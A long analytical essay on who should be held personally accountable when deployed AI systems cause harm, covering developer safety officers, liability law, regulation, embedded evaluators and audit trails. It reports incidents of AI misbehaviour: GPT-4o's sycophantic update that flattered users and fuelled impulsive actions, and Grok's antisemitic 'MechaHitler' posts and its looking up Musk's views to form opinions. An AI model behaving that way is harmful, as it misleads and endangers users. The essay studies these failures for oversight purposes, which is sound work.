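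The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, among other things, but not missing out on a loan. Alder's applicants would therefore have no claim under it, even if Alder were in the EU. A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may exclude this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for models whose failures nobody knows how to predict.

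### Why some people want personal liability too

Defenders of personal liability object that fining a company mostly punishes people who had no part in the decision. The Heritage Foundation's *Rethinking Vicarious Criminal Liability* points out that shareholders ultimately pay a company's criminal fines, though in large public companies they don't control the employees who broke the law. Shareholders also receive the extra profit from a hurried release, so making them pay for the harm isn't obviously unfair. But by the time the company is fined, the manager who hurried the release may have collected a bonus and left. Arlen and Kraakman accept that managers can gain from misconduct that costs their company money, and that regulators may need to target individuals as well as companies.

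Mills also objected that companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. Economists don't necessarily see this as a fault. If a company pays for all the harm an update causes and still profits, releasing the update may be worthwhile. The objection is stronger when the company expects to pay for only part of the harm it causes, or when the harm is a death, which no payment can put right.

Both the company and a person can be held liable. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in June 2026 and sought to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. In a private suit the next month, Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) named OpenAI, Altman and up to ten unidentified employees.

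Polinsky and Shavell recommend holding the company strictly liable and punishing employees only if they were careless. Employees then have a strong reason to take enough care, because doing so spares them any penalty, while the company still has to pay for accidents that careful staff couldn't prevent. But if courts often misjudge who was careless, employees may become too cautious or avoid useful work. This is a real danger when the standard is as unclear as Marsh's.

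Under this approach, Alder would have to compensate every applicant it wrongly refused, and Marsh would be fined only if she had failed to take reasonable steps. Alder would also have to stop paying her a bonus for speed, because a large enough bonus could outweigh the fine.

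## The view that AI developers should have named officers of their own

When Alder's supplier moved it to a newer language model on 4 June, Helen Marsh had no say. She can't inspect her supplier's training data, question its engineers or delay its releases. Supporters of this view want a named person at the developer as well, who can hold a model back and must explain any decision to release it. The UK's senior managers rules don't require one, because they apply to Marsh's firm and not to her supplier.

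Having the developer check a model also saves effort. If 1,000 companies rent the same model and each tests a new version for eight hours, the testing takes 8,000 hours in total. Most of that time goes to the same questions, and none of the companies can see how the developer trained the model. The developer could learn more in a tenth of the time. It can also look for dangers that no customer has a reason to test for, such as whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

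But the developer probably wouldn't have found Alder's problem. It may not know that a lender uses its model to score irregular incomes, and it has never seen Alder's summaries or limits for human review. An officer at the developer could therefore add to Marsh's work but couldn't replace her.

Today's officers have a narrower job than this. Most deal with catastrophic risks, such as weapons, large cyberattacks and models that escape human control. An officer at Alder's supplier could follow every rule described below without ever considering loan applicants.

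### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has the most clearly defined officer of this kind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, notes that the company promised in the first version of its safety policy, in 2023, to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, defines the officer as a "designated member of staff" responsible for carrying out the policy.

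The policy doesn't name this officer, but Anthropic has done so publicly. In October 2024, the company announced in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, was taking over the role from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder.

The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, makes sure the safety work has enough resources and deals with reports that someone has broken the policy. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. Staff draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The officer and the chief executive then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company's plans for its models can go ahead. They must report their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. If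 the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

This seems to give the officer a veto, but the policy doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. One more sentence could settle this by barring the model's release until the board has heard from both.

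Many updates never reach the officer in this formal way. Anthropic doesn't produce a Risk Report for each release. Between reports, it publishes an analysis of a single model only when it publicly releases one significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed, or when it finds that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

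Both tests are mainly about how powerful a model is. The instruction to keep replies short, which made Claude Code slightly worse in April, would have met neither. That is reasonable for a policy about catastrophes, but an update can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable, for example by weakening a filter that blocks questions about pathogens. Anthropic promises to keep the safeguards it has described or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next Risk Report, which could be six months away.

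The October 2024 version of the policy counted small updates together, requiring a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that includes better methods as well as more hardware) or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. The current schedule also partly accounts for small updates, since each Risk Report covers every publicly available model, including those that have changed only a little.

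In 2024 Anthropic disclosed a small failure to meet its own standard for safety testing. It had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It judged that the risk was minimal and that the delay had improved the tests. It then extended the deadline to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush.

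The explanation is plausible, and few companies would have volunteered that they were three days late. But a bank manager who misses a regulator's deadline can't change the deadline. At Anthropic, the officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The officer also interprets and applies the policy. The company has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It would be hard to show that officers had broken a standard they help rewrite so often.

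The officer faces some checks. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and at least one board member must receive any report about the officer. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. The policy sets no penalty for an officer who gets a decision wrong.

### How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI divide the job

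OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), assigns responsibility to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law on advanced AI, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible in the EU, where its board of directors oversees the most serious risks. The document describes OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of the company's approach. Under that older framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive has chosen) accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The decision is therefore made by one person, who also has the most reasons to want a release.

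OpenAI also has safety managers, but it is hard to tell who does what. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that the company was looking for a head of preparedness to lead the technical work under the framework. Eight months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the preparedness team's work among existing teams, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

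Either arrangement could work. But a British bank that reorganised in this way would have to update its senior managers' statements of responsibilities and send them to the regulators. An outsider who wants to know who was responsible for biological risk at OpenAI in July has only a newspaper report and the company's denial.

OpenAI's rules on updates are more sensitive to changes in how people use a model than Anthropic's are. For models covered by the EU AI Act, OpenAI promises to revise its risk report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Further training, a new connection to other systems, or a serious incident might cause this. OpenAI also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need revising, and it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

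Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability can go on general release only after a governance body has found its safety case adequate. Later versions of the model need a new assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. xAI, now part of SpaceX, came closer to naming individuals. In its August 2025 framework, it planned to have separate "risk owners" for areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it didn't publish their names.

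A committee knows more than any one officer and may be harder to bully. But after a bad release, each member can truthfully say that the others agreed. A company could keep the committee's expertise and still have someone to question by requiring the chair to record and defend the decision.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it must define who is responsible for serious risks at each level of the organisation, give those people enough resources and promote a healthy attitude to risk. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, has written a sample framework with a section on each of these.

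The code also describes a division of labour that it presumes to be good enough:

- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives who run research and products own the risks that their work creates.
- An executive who runs neither of these supports and monitors the others.
- An internal auditor, or someone similar, checks that the system works.

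This scheme separates the people who build models from the person who monitors them. A chief science officer like Kaplan would own the risk, and somebody else would monitor it. Anthropic's policy allows one person to do both. That may be unavoidable in a small company, where few people understand the models well enough, but Anthropic is no longer small. The code makes people accountable within the company but doesn't require it to tell the public who they are.

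The code's rules on updates are the most useful part for models that keep changing. A company must revise its Model Report, which it sends to the EU's AI Office, when something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the new risk assessment and revise the report before releasing the change. So a person responsible for the report can delay an update and cite a rule for doing so.

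For its most capable models, the company must also revise the report at least every six months. It can skip a revision if the model hasn't materially changed since the last one, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it is at least as safe as a model the company has already assessed. The first exception depends on how much the model has changed since the report was last revised, not since the previous version of the model, so small updates that add up to a large change still require a revision.

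The weak point is the word "materially", because the developer makes the first judgement about whether an update is small enough to go ahead without a new assessment. Someone at Alder judged a shorter summary harmless in the same way. A named officer would be most useful here, and could keep a list of the updates the company judged immaterial, with a reason for each, so that the AI Office could examine a sample.

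If a provider violates the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act has no equivalent penalty for the company executive who was responsible for the risk.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to a summary by Anthropic, which supported the bill, large developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report on a powerful new model before they deploy it, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. The duty to publish a report also applies to a substantially modified version of an existing model, but the law does not define "substantially". Many of the changes described so far, such as a new prompt or a different default setting, would probably not count as substantial.

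SB 53 requires developers to have internal governance practices that put their framework into effect, but they can choose the practices. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, according to TensorFeed, a website that covers AI, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The company pays the penalty, which is small for one with billions of dollars in revenue. The law's protection for whistleblowers may matter more, because a developer that departs from its own framework has to worry that an employee will report it.

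An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have given individuals a more prominent role. It would have required developers to designate senior staff to ensure that employees followed the safety protocol, and the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a statement of compliance every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which passed a year later with much less industry opposition, contains neither requirement. Dropping them probably helped only a little to make the new bill acceptable, since SB 1047 would also have exposed companies to much greater liability.

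New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. In June 2025 the legislature passed a version that required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after the legislature agreed to amendments that largely replaced its text with California's. The final law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an office in the state's financial regulator, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Even the June version would have fined only the company, so the designated person would have faced no personal penalty.

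### Named individuals in China and at makers of self-driving cars

Since March 2022, China has required providers of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion to register them with the internet regulator, and the authorities have extended the system to generative AI. When registering, providers must name the person responsible for the algorithm's security. The public register lists the company and the algorithm but not that person.

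A company has ten working days to correct its registered details after they change, so the filing doesn't delay a model update. The filing has some value because it gives officials someone to call, and China's cybersecurity law lets them fine the managers directly responsible for certain violations. But the system mainly serves state control of information, and having a name also helps officials who want to pressure a company.

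The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives an individual a more precise duty. A company that wants to put a self-driving car on British roads must be authorised, and it must ensure the car keeps driving safely and legally. That duty covers software updates without the Act having to list them. The company must also nominate an individual responsible for the information it gives the authorities. If the company gives false information about safety, or withholds information it should have given, it commits a crime, and so can the nominated individual. The individual has a defence if they took reasonable precautions and showed due diligence. The offence can lead to prison, with a heavier sentence if someone dies or is seriously injured. The government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

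The nominated individual is responsible for whether the company told the truth about the car, and doesn't have to guarantee how the car will drive. This arrangement would suit AI developers because a person can make sure that the company reports the tests it ran, including the ones that went badly, and that standard would stay the same however often the model changed.

At Alder's supplier, such a person would answer for the notice in the public log. If the supplier used the notice to tell customers they need not do anything, when its own tests had shown that scores for irregular incomes had fallen, it would have misled Alder and the officer would have to explain how. If the supplier had never tested irregular incomes, it might have written the same notice honestly. A duty to be truthful doesn't oblige anyone to look for problems, so it needs to be paired with a requirement to do a minimum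 amount of testing.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Its four layers are controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Basu summarised the terms more critically, as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

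The accord now has deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

None of the four layers is a person, so a company could form a team, hire an auditor and brief its board without telling anyone outside the company who is responsible for a release. But a safety team needs a head and an auditor needs someone to report to, so the companies will have to choose these people anyway. The January standards could call for companies to publish the names and say which releases each person can stop. A company that ignored the accord would break a public promise, but its officers would face no legal penalty under it.

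### Outside evaluators who work inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outsiders observe these decisions from inside the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in the autumn that companies accept *embedded evaluators*, who work for an independent organisation but have much the same access as employees. Anthropic (October 2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff such access, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

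Evaluators like these could catch some of what the formal triggers miss. An evaluator who sees the company's internal messages may learn, months before the next Risk Report, that staff are worried about an update. Evaluators can also compare the officer's account of a decision with what the engineers knew at the time, which gives an officer who expects that comparison a reason to ask better questions.

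The evaluators can't stop a release, though, and they are there because the company invited them. A bank examiner represents an authority that can fine the bank or restrict its business, and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave. Six people also can't follow every change at a company of Anthropic's size, so they would do better to choose a few updates at random and investigate them thoroughly.

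Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers models that could largely automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review in other cases too, and it must approve the choice of reviewers, so the officer and the chief executive can't make that choice alone.

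*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for the law to require embedded evaluators. This would answer the objection that companies can dismiss them, provided that the law also let someone other than the company choose them.

### Can an employee check their own employer?

The most common objection to safety officers is that the company they are supposed to restrain also pays them and can dismiss them. An officer who delays profitable models too often may lose the job in a reorganisation. Even an officer whose job is secure may hesitate for financial reasons. If an officer owns $50 million of the company's shares and a month's delay would lower the share price by 2%, holding back the model for a month would cost the officer $1 million.

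A co-founder like Kaplan or McCandlish is hard to fire and can speak to the chief executive as an equal, but probably owns a lot of shares, and so has money at stake in a release. A compliance officer hired from outside may have little money at stake, but is much easier to replace. The company could reduce both problems by letting only the board fire the officer, and by paying the officer in a way that doesn't depend on release dates or the share price.

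Employees in other industries do act as a check on their employers. Qualified Persons in medicine factories can do so because the quarantine on uncertified batches and the rules of their profession protect them. An AI safety officer has neither protection. The company can overrule the officer and go ahead with a release, and no professional body will ask an officer who agreed to a release to explain why.

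The best evidence that a developer will stop for safety's sake came on 30 November, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This costly step counts against the idea that commercial pressure always wins. But Amodei, the chief executive, announced the decision, and it's evidence about him more than about the officer, whose approval the policy requires for going ahead but not for stopping. The officer's independence will matter when the chief executive wants to release a model and the officer doesn't.

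Without legal protection, an officer has to depend on colleagues taking the role seriously. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with a relatively strong safety culture but still considers it inadequate. Culture can also change quickly when a company grows or its shareholders change, so relying on it for long seems unwise.

### A senior managers regime for developers?

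The other main objection is that these officers have little to lose. Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework set no personal penalty, and neither do the American laws or the EU code. An officer who approves a disastrous update could lose their job and reputation, but so could the engineer who wrote it. Most of these arrangements therefore fall short of a named-person regime.

There are good reasons not to punish an officer for a mistaken judgement about risk. The field is young, and honest experts disagree about which tests a model should pass. An officer who faced a large fine might also disclose less, and Anthropic might never have mentioned that it was three days late. These reasons don't apply to an officer who hides a test result or signs a report without reading it.

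A detailed plan to extend the UK's senior managers rules to AI developers is hard to find. Amodei's five principles for legislation are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models; they don't include a named officer. SB 1047's signed statement and the Automated Vehicles Act's nominated individual come closest, but each covers only part of what the senior managers rules do.

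Copying the whole UK regime would be difficult, because AI developers have no supervisor with powers like those of the FCA and the PRA. The "reasonable steps" standard would also be a problem. It is already unclear for bankers, and a safety officer at an AI developer would have almost nothing to guide them except other developers' policies, which change every few months.

A smaller scheme would be practical sooner. Each developer would register one officer for every model it sells, and customers could look up the name. The officer would certify that the company's safety reports and release notes were accurate and complete, keep the list of updates the company had judged immaterial, and have the right to take a disagreement to the board. A regulator could fine or disqualify an officer who certified something they knew to be false or hadn't made a reasonable effort to check. Marsh would still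 have had to test the new model herself, but on 4 June she would have known whom to ask about the changes, and that person would have had a strong reason to answer truthfully.

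## Whether harm can be traced to one person across many training runs

A named officer at Alder's supplier could have told Helen Marsh what changed on 4 June, but perhaps not who had made the new model score irregular incomes lower. Hundreds of people may have worked on that model, some of them years earlier, and possibly none of them thought about loan applicants. A regulator that wants to sanction a person as well as a company needs a way to connect one of those people to the harm.

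### The problem of many hands

Political theorists call this the *problem of many hands*. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) observed that many officials contribute to a government's decisions in different ways, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual answers are to blame the person at the top or the whole group. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each person did, knew and could have done instead.

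Thompson (2017) explains the test in more detail in *Designing Responsibility*. People are responsible for an outcome to the extent that something they did or failed to do helped cause it, and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Much of the argument is about excuses. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true in a large organisation, but if it excused one person it would excuse everyone, and nobody would be responsible. "I didn't know" fails if the person should have known. An executive can be responsible without foreseeing a subordinate's exact mistake, if they should have foreseen that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because staff had strong reasons to finish quickly. People who say "I had no choice" usually had other choices, but unpleasant ones.

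Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. Perhaps nobody caused "the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill", but particular people skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Even with this method, the total blame investigators assign to individuals can still look small beside the damage.

Some philosophers think the problem is less severe than it sounds. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that people are too quick to conclude that a group caused a harm for which no member is responsible. In related work, they distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Fragmented responsibility is much easier to work with, because lawmakers can decide which fragments a named person must answer for.

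The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, list the four barriers to accountability she described: many hands, developers dismissing errors as unavoidable bugs, people blaming the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies owning software without being liable for what it does.

### Where the hands are in training

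A model's behaviour depends on people who may never meet. Some choose the data, and others design the rewards and decide how much each should count. Developers may also merge several checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) by averaging their weights. If the merged model has a fault that no checkpoint had, the people who ran each training run won't find it in their own work. Evaluators then decide what to measure, and someone approves the launch. After a failure, the people who trained the model can say that the evaluators should have caught the problem, and the evaluators can say that they didn't create it.

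Staff also leave, but the effects of their work pass from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. A safety researcher had noticed the word a few times and asked colleagues to check for it, but the increase didn't seem alarming. With GPT-5.4 the pattern became much more obvious, and staff looked for the cause.

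An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI had trained this personality with a separate reward. In 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited, that reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused model outputs as training data. OpenAI retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins even more often, although it never had a Nerdy personality.

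A company can sometimes trace a behaviour through several models to a single reward, but it is harder to identify a person at fault. Suppose the habit had been marking down people with irregular incomes. Whoever designed the reward for the Nerdy personality could hardly have predicted that it would affect a later model without that personality, and might have left before anyone noticed. But once staff had found the cause, anyone who reused the unfiltered data would have had little excuse. The person most at fault may therefore be someone who became involved well after the original mistake.

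### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had about 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was excessively agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. A week later the company gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

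The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the sycophancy worse.

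The automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI also has experienced staff test each model by hand. Some of them thought this one "felt" slightly off, though by the company's account they were more concerned with tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and launched the update.

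By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI staff could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has said that launching the model was "the wrong call".

Under Thompson's test, whoever approved the launch is the strongest candidate to be named responsible, because that person helped to cause the outcome, had heard about the testers' doubts and could have waited. The engineers who added the feedback reward have a good defence, since their change had passed its own tests. The people who chose the launch tests have a weaker defence, because they did not measure a risk that colleagues had already raised.

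The approver deserves more blame for overruling a specific warning than for discounting a vague feeling, and accounts differ on which the testers expressed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. A written record of the testers' comments would settle the matter, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

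OpenAI's explanation also names nobody. It lists OpenAI as the author and says "we decided to launch the model". Thompson criticised the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 for similar wording, such as "Information was not shared". Thompson thinks investigators don't have to publish names but do need to know which individuals made which decisions. Otherwise they can't tell whether a person failed or the job gave them no chance of succeeding.

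If OpenAI had been subject to something like the UK's senior managers rules, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, would have been the obvious person to name. The Decoder reports that under Turley the share of users who came back each day or week became a key measure of success. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Khaleej Times' reprint of the investigation, OpenAI's spokesperson defended this by saying that people return to a product because it's useful. Naming Turley would have required him to explain the launch and the measures behind it, but it wouldn't have shown that he was to blame.

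OpenAI promised to approve each model's behaviour explicitly before launch, and to block a launch over problems it can't measure precisely. That would at least make the approval a distinct decision, but the company would also need to record who made it.

### Grok's unauthorised edits and old instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok had a run of failures in 2025, and two of them looked like the work of one person. In February, users noticed a line in its published system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk, who owned the company, had not been involved,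 and that staff removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

Few cases could be easier to trace, since one person wrote one sentence that anyone could read. But eWeek reports Babuschkin as saying that code reviewers had missed the change too. The employee was responsible for a bad edit, while whoever ran the reviews was responsible for a process that let it reach the public. Babuschkin said publicly where the employee used to work but named neither person.

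At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the prompt again, this time to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement, in which the company called the edit unauthorised and said the person had got around its review process. xAI promised extra checks and began publishing its prompts on GitHub. It didn't disclose who had made the change, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) notes.

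Anyone who deliberately avoids a review is at fault, and no manager can prevent every such act. But by May, whoever controlled access to Grok's prompt knew from February that one employee's edit could reach users without proper approval. Thompson's test doesn't require them to have foreseen this particular edit, only something like it, so the case against that manager is much stronger in May than it was in February.

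The worst failure came in July, and xAI didn't blame it on a rogue employee. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July to code Grok relied on had restored discarded instructions. Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

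Staff removed parts of Grok's instructions, watched what changed, and identified three passages as the cause: not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. Together these led Grok to echo extremist posts when it should have refused. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI had also recently told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased, but that instruction wasn't among the three the company blamed.

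One person may have written those passages, another may have stopped using them without deleting them, and a third may have shipped the update that revived them. Each may have thought the old text was harmless. The fairest person to name would be whoever was responsible for testing changes to Grok before they went live, since a few dozen trial replies to hostile posts might have exposed the problem. Grok's replies to users included the claim that the company had "fixed a bug", which closely matches the wording of one of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability.

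A few days later xAI reported further problems that involved no new edit by staff. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), its latest model, Grok 4, searched the web when asked for its surname and found the MechaHitler meme. When asked for an opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. The surname answer traces back to the previous week's failure and to everyone who had joked about it online.

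French prosecutors have taken a simpler approach in a wider investigation of X, the social network where Grok posts. They summoned Musk and the former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, as X's managers "at the time of the events", according to Khaleej Times' *France summons Musk for questioning as X deepfake backlash grows* (2026). They called other employees as witnesses. The alleged offences include complicity in spreading sexual images of children and in denying crimes against humanity. Euronews (2026) reports that neither Musk nor Yaccarino attended the voluntary interviews in April. A summons doesn't show that either did anything wrong. Yaccarino had left X nine months before the interviews, so resigning doesn't stop prosecutors from summoning someone about their time in charge.

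### Dividing the harm between two changes

Suppose investigators know exactly which changes caused a harm. Changes A and B would each have caused 1 unit of harm alone, but together they caused 10. The changes to GPT-4o also seem to have been worse in combination.

Holding each team responsible for the harm it could have prevented would count most of the damage twice. If the company had left out either A or B, the harm would have been 1 unit instead of 10, so each seems to account for 9. Together that makes 18 units, but there were only 10.

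The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a method in 1953 that avoids this. It adds the changes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each change's effect across those orders.

| Order | Harm added by A | Harm added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 9 |
| B, then A | 9 | 1 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

The shares now add up to 10. This is a reasonable way to divide a bill, but it doesn't show who was at fault. If A's team tested carefully and B's team hid a bad result, each still gets 5. The method also ignores the order in which the changes were made. If B's team added their change a year after A's, they could have tested the two together, but A's team couldn't have, because B didn't exist yet.

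The shares also depend on whom the investigators include. If neither change can reach users without Carol's approval, adding her decision to the calculation gives her about 3.7 units and reduces A and B to about 3.2 each. If a second person must also approve, the two approvers get about 2.7 each and the changes about 2.3 each. Each team's share has then fallen by more than half, even though A and B are the same as before. A company that divided penalties this way could reduce everyone's penalty by requiring more approvals.

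Shapley's method also takes a lot of testing. Two changes need four versions of the model (with neither change, only A, only B, and both), five changes need 32, and ten need 1,024. If the changes are to prompts or settings, a company can easily test many of these versions, as xAI did with its instructions. If each version needs its own training run, the company will have to train only a few and estimate from those. To test its five changes from June, Alder would also have to simulate the employer's old shifts, because it can't rerun them.

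### What records can prove

Investigators can't do any of this without knowing what changed. A *lineage record* is the stored history of the data, code, training runs and approvals that produced a version. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the example of a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that turns out to be unsuitable for the customer. The bank needs to know which version was running that day, which prompt and settings it used, who approved it and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many companies, that information is scattered across experiment logs, configuration files and emails.

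Ojewale and colleagues propose a single audit trail, a dated record that would show any later tampering. It would link each technical change to the decision behind it, including approvals, exceptions to the usual rules and the reasons for them. They have published free software that does this for common ways of building with language models. Alder could have used such a trail to see that the June changes overlapped and who at Alder had made them.

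It would be less useful for finding out what happened at the supplier. Ojewale and colleagues want companies to use shared identifiers so that each can keep its own part of the history and investigators can join the parts. That only helps if the supplier keeps such a record and agrees to share it or is forced to.

Even a complete, tamper-proof trail can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. An approval log can prove that a manager clicked "approve" at 4:10 p.m., but not that the manager had read or understood the test report. The trail also won't include a warning that a tester gave only in conversation. It records the order of events but not their causes, so to learn whether an update caused a harm, the company must keep the old versions and test them again.

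A log may also record an account instead of a person. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, report that automated accounts now outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. They also warn that an AI agent can take a series of individually authorised steps and reach a result that nobody approved. Companies would need to link every automated account to a person who is responsible for it.

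There is little evidence yet on how much audit trails help in practice. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that researchers had argued for most of the proposed mechanisms without measuring how well they work. Even a perfect log of approvals is of limited use if nobody had the authority to refuse, and *LAAF* says that deployments "routinely lack a named accountable actor".

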